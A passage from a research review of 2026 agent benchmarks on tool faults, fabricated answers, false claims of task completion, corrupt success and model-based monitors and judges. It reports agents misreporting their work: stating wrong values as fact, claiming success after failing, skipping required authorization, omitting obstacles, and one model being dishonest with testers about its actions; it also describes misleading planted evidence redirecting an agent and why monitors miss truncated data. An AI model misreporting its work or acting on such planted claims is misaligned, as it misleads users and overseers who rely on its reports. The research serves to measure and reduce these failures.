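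Newer models did not do well on a harder test. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical records of the first steps in nine e-commerce workflows that were already in use. Each record ended with a correct value, a plausible wrong one or an error. A wrong value might describe someone who mostly watches local football as interested in "blockchain", because one video mentioned it. The models noticed 21% to 34% of the wrong values and 47% to 59% of the errors. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best at noticing wrong values, but its success rate still fell from 77% with the correct value to 40% with the wrong one. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

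These rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because an agent had to both name the anomaly and act on it. Some errors also left few clues. Models noticed 34% of numbers that had moved into a neighbouring range, but only 10% of categories that had become too broad or too narrow.

### From noticing to recovering

Noticing a fault was only weakly tied to recovery in Kraishan's experiment. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they treated the fault as a problem and in 55.7% of those where they did not. This comparison mixes faults of different difficulty, since a missing tool is easy to notice but hard to work around. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. Controlling for the model as well reduced the ratio to 1.3, and it was no longer statistically significant.

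The measure of recovery explains part of this. A run counted as recovered if it left the environment in the same final state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so the 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values is close to the maximum. But the wrong values appeared only in the tool replies and the environment stayed correct, so an agent could read a false fuel level, report it to the user and still count as recovered.

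Zhang, Lin and colleagues graded whether the agent's answer resolved the user's request. When agents noticed a quiet error and called the source tool again, they succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% when they noticed but did not call it again. The benchmark was built so that a repeated call could return the correct value, but in 58% of the runs where agents noticed the error, the last value they had received from that tool was still wrong.

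Repeating a call was not always enough either. One agent recovered the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but then redefined the period it was supposed to examine and chose the wrong comment from a live broadcast.

### Confident wrong answers

The worst outcome for a user is a wrong answer that looks like a normal result. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured how often this happens in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Their agents used real files and databases, a command line and a local web server to complete 30 tasks with known answers. For 2,100 runs that included a planned fault, a judging model classified each final answer as *correct*, an *honest failure* (the agent reported that data was unavailable or gave no result) or a *fabrication* (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact).

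| Agent's model | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |

The Llama models date from 2024 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025, so DeepSeek-V4 was the only recent model. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model with a high success rate may still not report its failures honestly.

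The type of fault mattered too. The next table combines the four agents and shows five of the nine faults:

| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truncated data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one case of truncated data, an agent received half of the rows in a table, added them up and reported $32,000 as the revenue "across all rows". The right answer was $48,750. The agent's numbers were real and it added them correctly, so "fabrication" is a harsh word for the error, but the user still got a false total.

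Another experiment varied only what the tool returned, keeping the task and the faulted call the same. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. Agents evidently fabricate less when they can tell that data is missing.

The agents rarely questioned incomplete data. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulted call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts the faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on it. Repeating the call would probably not have repaired the data, because both faults persisted on a retry. But an agent could have received an intact answer by asking the database for the total or the number of rows, because truncation could not shorten a one-row reply.

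The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the truncation fault took effect, it could not degrade the reply.

### Why a monitor missed the truncated data

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor with two parts. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each further step and can send the agent advice. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor carries out a series of checks, most of them in ordinary code:

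- If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, a program recomputes it from the rows that the agent retrieved.
- The program looks for the answer's main values in the tools' replies and objects if none of them appears there.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
- A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

After the monitor objects, the agent can revise its answer once. The full monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With only the code-based checks on the final answer, fabrication was 13.4%, so language models contributed part of the gain. The code is good at catching made-up numbers because they usually appear nowhere in the tools' replies. An early version that only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated worked badly. Of its 118 objections,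 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

On truncated data, the full monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version with code-based final checks did not lower it (40.7%). Truncated data produces no error, so the supervising model did not intervene in 224 of the 324 runs. The code-based checks could not detect the problem either, because the monitor compares the answer with the agent's observations, and both lack the same rows. In the revenue example, the rows that the agent received add up to $32,000, so the answer passes.

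### Does it help to tell agents to check?

Kraishan added one line to the two Claude Haiku variants' prompt, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The line made almost no difference. The variants treated 60.6% of quiet failures as problems without it and 59.6% with it.

Other instructions worked better. When Sun, Min and colleagues warned models that the calculator could be wrong and asked them to verify its output, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% when it also reasoned step by step. But those models had only one result to check, while Kraishan's agents were in the middle of a longer task.

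Task length cannot be the whole explanation, because the warning in ToolMaze also helped during multi-step work. On tasks with a temporary quiet fault, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 7% to 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%, although MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve. The warning described what to look for (missing fields, unreasonable values and data of the wrong type) and what to do if a step could not be completed. An impossible value is also easier to recognise than a number that has moved by 20%.

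An instruction can make agents notice more errors without making them succeed more often. Zhang, Lin and colleagues told three models to treat every result as possibly unreliable and to take an extra step to consider whether to verify it. All three noticed more errors, and GLM-5.2 called the source tool again more than three times as often. Success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not rise at all.

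Telling agents to be honest also has a limited effect. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, the overall fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7%. But on truncated data it rose from 38% to 40%, presumably because agents that think their data is complete see nothing to report.

### Does reasoning help agents notice?

Two of these studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps:

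| | Kraishan | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A reasoning model and its ordinary sibling | The same agent with and without written reasoning |
| Measure | Whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem | Whether the final answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure |
| Result | Reasoning models noticed 9.3 points less often | Fabrication rose 8.3 points without reasoning |

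The comparisons differ in how much reasoning the weaker side could do. Kraishan's prompt told every agent to work step by step, so the ordinary models could also write down their thoughts. The experiment therefore tested the effect of up to 2,048 tokens of additional reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning, so their agents produced only actions.

Kraishan's measure may also undercount what reasoning models notice, because faults that an agent noticed but didn't mention were counted as missed. The 9.3-point gap covers loud failures as well as quiet ones, and extra reasoning seems unlikely to make a model overlook an explicit error message. It seems more likely that reasoning models sometimes dealt with the error without mentioning it. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often than their counterparts, which fits this explanation. Recovery was about the same in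 both groups.

The gap also varied a lot between families, from 16.6 points for Qwen to 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek gap was not statistically significant, and the Claude gap disappeared under another reasonable analysis. The results are a reason not to assume that a reasoning model will be better at noticing faults, but they do not establish that it will be worse.

Kaynar and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a narrower claim, because they tested each model with and without written reasoning, and all four fabricated more without it. The share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, so written reasoning did not help agents solve more tasks. It mainly led them to report failure where they would otherwise have given a confident wrong answer. This supports letting an agent write a few thoughts before it acts, but it does not show that longer reasoning is better.

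The calculator experiment gives some support to both sides. When GPT-3.5 received no warning, step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 23% to 46%. But when it only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 79% to 70%. In most of the errors that models made with reasoning on this task, they miscopied the original problem and then rejected a correct result. More reasoning also does not replace outside warnings, since warnings from Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor still helped agents with a larger reasoning budget.

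### Failures that the reply does not reveal

An agent can sometimes spot a wrong value by reading a tool's reply carefully, but it can't detect a false report of success that way. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated airline. The agent tries to change a reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays as it was. The agent can only find this out by reading the reservation again.

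If an agent then tells the customer that the change went through, it may have ignored contrary evidence or never received any. He and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing two steps. T_E is the step at which the agent has received evidence that contradicts the tool's claim, and T_S is the step at which it first uses the information in question. The agent can have ignored the evidence at T_S only if T_E < T_S.

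The table shows when each model received the contrary evidence, over 25 to 30 runs per model:

| Model | Before first use | Only afterwards | Never |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Agents relied on the false claim of success in 101 of the 141 runs. They did so in all 84 runs where they had not yet seen the unchanged reservation, but in only 17 of the 57 where they had. Most of these errors therefore came from not looking rather than from misreading the evidence.

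Whether an agent checked the reservation had little to do with how advanced its model was. DeepSeek Flash usually reread it, while the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro never did. After He and colleagues removed a small cue to reread the reservation, agents did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report of success in all 115. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but a habit that depends on such a cue may not improve with general ability.

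### Acting on stale or wrong evidence

Agents also read logs, notes and web pages written by other people or programs, and these can be out of date or deliberately misleading. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents EnvTrustBench, a benchmark for this problem. In its example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to an address. The agent reads a claim that this address is obsolete and that it should use another one. The original address still works, and the agent could check this, but it sends the report to the other address.

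They call this an *evidence-grounding defect*. The agent treats a claim it has observed as sufficient reason to act, does not check it against current evidence that is available, and ends up doing the wrong thing. Every test case has a correct path, a false path and some way to tell which is right. The *environmental misgrounding rate* is the share of scored runs that end on the false path:

EMR = N_false / N_total × 100%

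The EnvTrustBench paper, *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, lists five sources of misleading evidence: stored files, feedback from running programs, outdated state, notes used as memory, and programs the agent can run.

Across 55 cases and 14 combinations of model and harness, agents followed the false path in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1. All were available by May 2026, and most now have stronger successors. Averages ranged from 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 96.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the OpenClaw harness.

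The averages combine very different results from different tasks. When the agent had to decide whether a database migration could go ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never followed the false path, while GPT-5.5 in Codex always did. In the run that Sheng and colleagues examined closely, Claude read a downloaded helper program before running it, found that it would overwrite the decision, and checked the authoritative records instead. But the same model followed the false path every time when it had to choose which billing records to use.

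The benchmark shows how agents behave once they encounter a misleading claim. Sheng and colleagues emphasise that these rates do not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Every case contains such a claim, and the software that generated the cases used the results of earlier rounds to guide later ones.

Sheng and colleagues also inspected the code of four open-source harnesses. All four could stop an agent from running a command without permission, but none could force an agent to confirm a claim before acting on it.

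## Do agents know whether the task is done?

An agent that has trusted a wrong reply or missed a failed action often reports that the task is complete. If the state shows otherwise, the report is a *false success*. A false success can do more harm than an admitted failure, because the user has no reason to look for a problem. For example, a customer who believes a refund is on its way will wait for it.

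### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests from a simulated user. The benchmark's software compares the final state with the correct one, and 1,730 of the runs had failed. Advani sorted these by the agent's closing message:

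| Type of request | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

A user who has just received a claim of success needs to know what share of such claims are false. That share also depends on how many runs succeed. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended in a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false (11% for airline requests, 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom).

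In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated user can also change the state and check it. If the agent announces that a phone's connection works again, the user can look at the phone and object, and the conversation continues. That would explain the low rate, but Advani treats it only as a hypothesis. There is only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two in other ways too.

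The rates also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, the two Claude 4.5 models in 30% to 35%, Gemini 3 and GLM-5 in 40% to 50%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Each rate combines all three domains, so a model that failed mostly on telecom tasks would tend to have a lower rate than one that failed mostly on retail tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

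Before its false claims of success, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to write out why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Its written reasoning was clearly no substitute for checking the result, but one model cannot settle the dispute over whether reasoning helps agents notice failures.

### How reliable the labels are

A program assigned the labels by searching each closing message for phrases from two lists. The first list contained claims such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The second contained admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". The program labeled a message a false success if it matched only the first list, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and "unclear" if it matched both or neither.

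A person then read 200 of the labelled runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures, and agreed with the program on 91.5%. That is good agreement, but the sample left out the unclear runs, which make up a fifth of all failures. A run in which the agent writes "I am sorry for the delay, your refund has been processed" is labelled unclear, because the apology is on the second list.

A failing grade also doesn't show which part of the task went wrong. Suppose an agent issues a refund that the airline's rules forbid. The run fails, and the program labels the message "your refund has been processed" a false success, even though the refund went through. Some of the 616 false successes may therefore be bad decisions that the agent reported accurately.

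### The 75.8% figure for AppWorld

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, where some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so their language doesn't need to be interpreted. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 75.8%.

That figure comes from old models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) and a selected subset of runs. Advani used only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never wrote "fail", whatever happened. Advani also left out 1,042 runs of the two chosen designs in which the agent stopped without writing anything. If all of those runs failed, as seems likely, counting them lowers the share of failures with a false claim to about 49%.

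Either way, someone relying on these agents would often be misled. The two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those entries (71%) were false.

Agents were most likely to falsely claim success after failing the easiest tasks (88% of failures, compared with 70% on the hardest). On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, while those that admitted failure had made 37. In a typical false success, the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing and declared the task done.

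### Why model judges did poorly

A company could have a second model, a judge, read each finished run and flag suspicious ones. Advani tested this on about 95 false successes and 105 genuine ones from tau2-bench. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was in that verdict. Advani converted these answers into a suspicion score *s*.

The measure of quality is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting half:

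AUROC = P(s_false > s_genuine) + ½ · P(s_false = s_genuine)

A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows three of the conditions:

| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | Whole run plus task specification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
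| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | not tested |

The judges did no better with three other prompts, which had them go through a checklist, work through the run step by step, or judge the run without seeing anything the agent had written. Their weak scores with the task specification are the most surprising, because the specification listed the actions the agent should have taken. All five judges are well behind the best models of late 2026.

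Advani's explanation is that judges mistake confident language for evidence. Among runs that had failed, they rated those ending in an admission of failure as much more likely to have failed than those ending in a claim of success. This resembles the agreement bias that Andrade and colleagues found in judges of web agents. But an admission of failure is evidence of failure, so even a careful judge would give it some weight. Removing the closing message helped only some of the judges, and none by much, so the wording cannot be the whole problem.

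Advani also reports that judges scored only 0.54 on AppWorld. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and every run in the test had failed. In one group of runs the agent had claimed success, and in the other it had admitted failure. A judge that correctly answered "no" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5, so the low score doesn't show that the judges judge badly.

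### What a simple word-based classifier adds

A much simpler program did better on tau2-bench. It counts words and word pairs in the closing message, gives more weight to those that are rare in other messages, and combines the counts using weights learned from labelled runs. Two versions scored 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks outside their training data. One version takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a model judge. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better than the simple program.

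Such a classifier partly learns which tasks tend to fail. One version scored 0.94 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, and 0.83 on new tasks. Scores fell below 0.70 when a classifier trained on airline requests judged retail requests, or the reverse. The simplest version recovered to 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain.

Advani's practical comparison looks even more one-sided. When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms were correct. The best judge caught only 13%, with 58% of its alarms correct. However, the published figures imply that the two faced very different test sets, since

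share of false successes = share flagged × share of alarms correct / share caught

By this calculation, false successes make up 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs could catch only 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the classifier's lead of roughly 0.2 in AUROC is the better comparison.

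The classifier doesn't verify the state either. If two runs end in the same words, it gives them the same score, whether or not the refund exists. Advani recommends using it to help a company choose which runs a person should read, and checking the agent's report directly against the environment when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### VIGIL: reaching the goal and knowing it

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and carry on after it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called VIGIL that measures both errors. VIGIL gives an agent tasks in a simulated house, such as finding an object, opening a fridge or moving something from one place to another. At each step the agent receives one image from its own viewpoint and isn't told whether its last action worked. It has to end the run itself by submitting a report, such as "success"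 or "fail", or "on" or "off" when the task is to read an appliance's state.

Each run gets two scores:

W = 1 if the final state meets the goal, and 0 otherwise

B = 1 if W = 1, the agent's last action was a report, and the report matches the state; 0 otherwise

Suppose the task is to turn on a lamp. There are four main outcomes:

| What happens | W | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The lamp stays off, and the agent reports failure or runs out of steps | 0 | 0 |
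| The lamp stays off, and the agent reports success | 0 | 0 |
| The lamp is on, but the agent keeps moving around until it runs out of steps | 1 | 0 |
| The lamp is on, and the agent reports success | 1 | 1 |

In the third outcome, the agent did everything it was asked to do except stop. The two scores distinguish this from the first two outcomes, which a single success score would not. But an honest report of failure and a false report of success both earn zero on each score, so Chen and colleagues also counted false reports.

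The table shows results for six of the 20 models on 1,000 tasks. The last column is calculated from the published figures and leaves out the 125 tasks in which the agent only has to read an object's state.

| Model | W | B | Goal reached, no report | False reports of success | Success reports that were true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 4 | 225 | 67% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 17 | 353 | 43% |
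| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 201 | 49 | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 166 | 153 | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4 | 302 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 15 | 650 | 19% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, but Doubao scored more than twice as high on B, mainly because InternVL often failed to report at all. In half of the runs where it had reached the goal, InternVL used up its remaining steps, mostly on moving around.

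Doubao reported success far more readily than InternVL, but most of its reports were false, while about two thirds of InternVL's were true. Doubao's B score therefore doesn't show that it is better at knowing when it has finished. An agent can raise its B score by claiming success whenever it stops, because a false claim scores no lower than no claim. When Chen and colleagues changed InternVL's final report to "success" in every run, adding a report where there was none, its B score rose from 17.4% to 29.1%.

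In the clearest example, Claude Sonnet 4 submitted a report in 94% of the runs where it had reached the goal and 92% of those where it had not, so a submitted report was almost no evidence that it had reached the goal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released much stronger models since.

### False reports without any progress

Chen and colleagues also measured how much progress each agent had made when it falsely reported success. Across the ten models they analyzed closely, 65% to 88% of these reports came when the agent had made none, meaning it had not moved closer to the target, changed any relevant object or met any other part of the goal.

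An agent that made zero progress may still have acted. It may have clicked on the wrong object or tried to open a fridge from too far away and, without feedback, treated the action as successful. Some models may also use the report simply to end the run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish these causes.

The agents' standard instructions included lines telling them not to report success just because it looked plausible. Chen and colleagues removed those lines and retested 20 open models, but no closed ones. W changed by at most 3.5 percentage points and B by at most 4.8, so the warnings had little effect on either score for these models.

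The agents made mistakes even when they had no physical work to do. In one task, the agent started in front of a closed microwave and had to report whether it was open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered correctly, but Doubao said it was open. Claude Sonnet 4 turned away, walked towards another object that resembled a microwave, and ended with the first microwave out of view.

### Does feedback on actions lead to better reports?

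An agent that wastes steps on a blocked path may have none left for a report. To find out how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues gave ten models two extra signals after each action. One showed when an object was too far away to use, and the other when something was blocking the path. Real robots often get similar information from their own sensors. Neither signal showed whether the agent had reached its goal.

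The table shows seven of the ten models, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | Change in W | Change in B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 |

With the signals, the first three models completed more tasks, and their correct reports increased by about as much or more. Qwen3.6-27B gained more in B than in W because it was much less likely to run out of steps before reporting. The other four models gained little in B, and Chen and colleagues conclude that better execution alone does not fix an agent's reporting.

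The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak for models such as GPT-5.4, because the signals barely raised W and there were few additional successes to report. InternVL is a better example because it ran into obstacles much less often with the signals but still ended about two thirds of its runs without a report.

Claude Sonnet 4 improved in a way that the B score doesn't capture. Its false reports fell by 23 percentage points, and its average number of steps per run rose from 6.8 to 10.8. Some of the false reports were replaced by runs with no report, and hardly any by correct reports, so its B score stayed almost the same. For a user, though, an agent that hasn't finished is usually better than one that wrongly claims it has.

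### Corrupt success

A correct end state can also hide a wrong procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this *corrupt success*. For example, an agent might skip a required authorization or invent a rule when it explains a refund to the customer.

They reviewed runs from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with GPT-5 as the judge. A success counted as clean only if it passed six tests: the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. The share of all runs that succeeded fell sharply under this standard:

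| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, clean | Airline, all successes | Airline, clean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were therefore corrupt, depending on the model and domain. Mistral Large 3 scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on ordinary retail successes but lower on clean ones. All three models now have stronger successors.

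The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes the judge found in the airline domain and confirmed about 95% of them. They did not read every run the judge passed, so they may have missed some violations. The standard is also strict, because a small misstatement about the rules disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized payment does. In a few cases the benchmark was at fault, because the simulated user ended the conversation in the same message that approved an action, before the agent could carry it out.

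Checking the final state would not catch most of these violations. If an agent must get a customer's consent before it cancels a booking, the database can look the same whether or not the agent asked. A verifier would need a record of the steps as well as a postcondition for the result.

### What developers report about newer models

The models in these studies are at least several months old. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, provide some evidence on newer models. They use different measures from Advani's and Chen's, so they do not give comparable rates of false success.

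OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes the company's finding that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Such a report can mislead a user even if a check for false claims finds nothing. For example, an agent might write that the tests passed and leave out the ones it could not run.

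OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, an earlier model it had planned to release in October, was also due in part to the model's inaccurate reports about its work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short in staying within its authorized scope and in how it described its work to users. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model was not honest with testers about which actions it had taken. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

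Anthropic has tested how honestly models summarize code, which is closer to measuring whether their claims of completion are true. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing the June 2026 system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has released newer models since.

Honesty did not improve in every respect. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes that model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and reports that it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An agent with either habit could easily overstate its results, though neither finding is specifically about finished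 tasks.

The June card also covered everyday use inside the company. Anthropic reviewed 886 real sessions with Claude Mythos 5 and found six recurring kinds of failure (*Mythos 5 Failure Log*, 2026). The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, and it presented guesses as facts. The 4.6% figure is for Fable 5, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that scores well on a summary test will check its work carefully in daily use.

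## How often should an agent check, and what does checking cost?

Skipping one easy check usually does no harm, because most actions work. Over a long task, though, the small chances of failure and the time spent on checks both add up.

### How undetected failures add up

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step works 95% of the time, and a single failed step ruins the task. An agent that never checks succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose the agent detects a share *d* of its failed steps and retries each of those once. If *p* is the chance that a step works the first time and *r* is the chance that a retry fixes it, the chance that a step ends well is

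q = p + (1 − p) · d · r

and the whole task succeeds with probability q²⁰. The table assumes that a retry works as often as a first attempt, so *r* is also 0.95. The two middle rates are the shares of quiet and loud failures that Kraishan's agents treated as problems.

| Failures detected | Chance that a step ends well | Chance that all 20 do |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95.0% | 36% |
| 58.8% (quiet failures) | 97.8% | 64% |
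| 91.3% (loud failures) | 99.3% | 88% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

With the estimates corrected for unrelated reports (44% and 88%), the middle results fall to 55% and 85%.

The calculation also assumes that steps fail independently, retries do no harm and checks raise no false alarms. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent failure a useful baseline, not an established law. It cites a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that agents repeated earlier mistakes in about 48% of the failed runs on ALFWorld and 33% of those on WebShop. If failures cluster like this, more runs have no failures, but catching the first failure in a run is worth more than the calculation suggests.

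The value of *r* is probably the most optimistic assumption. A retry often fails for the same reason as the first attempt, and retrying without checking can duplicate an action that worked. If only 30% of retries succeed, perfect detection raises the success rate of the 20-step task to only 49%.

### Built on Broken Assumptions

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how undetected failures affect later work. They divided the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. A language model wrote each request's specification from tests the project's developers had added. An agent receives one specification, changes the code and submits it. The next request arrives in a new conversation and starts from the code the agent left. Hidden tests grade every submission, but the agent never learns the results.

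The ten agents succeeded about 95% of the time when given a single request and code that had passed its tests. When they worked through a whole chain of requests on their own, they ended with code that passed every test in 51% of attempts. Only 39% of attempts had no failed request or broken test along the way, close to the 36% in the simple calculation.

Averaged over the ten models, a request succeeded 93% of the time when no earlier request was still failing, 88% when one was, 82% when two were, and 74% when three or more were. The requests that follow a failure also tend to be harder, so Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code, and failure rates were 9 to 19 percentage points lower. When the agents' own earlier code was tested and correct, they did only about 1 point worse on it than on the developers' code.

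In another version, the agent received a message after a failure saying that external verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the code before the next request. The message did not say what was wrong. The table compares one attempt per chain with and without these messages:

| Model | Chains completed, alone | Chains completed, with message | Chains with a newly broken test, alone | Chains with a newly broken test, with message |
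|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 74% | 21% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 70% | 28% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52% | 64% | 42% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 54% | 35% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51% | 67% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49% | 53% | 37% | 46% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 69% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 47% | 43% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 45% | 53% | 44% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 45% | 41% | 50% |

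Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, but three of the ten gains, those of the GPT models, could be due to chance. The repairs also broke more tests that had previously passed. Each repair took place in a new conversation, so the agent had to work out again what it had built. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

### Why perfect detection recovers so little

A related experiment with five models kept the same conversation going, so the agent could still see its earlier work. It counted a chain as complete only if every request passed, either at once or after one repair. Detection was perfect by design, and Cuadron and Gupta measured the repair rate separately, so the formula can predict the result. The fourth column below takes *p* from the chains completed alone and uses the measured repair rate as *r*:

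| Model | Completed alone | Failures repaired | Completed with checks, calculated | Completed with checks, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 66% | 45% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 45% | 70% | 68% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 29% | 60% | 56% |
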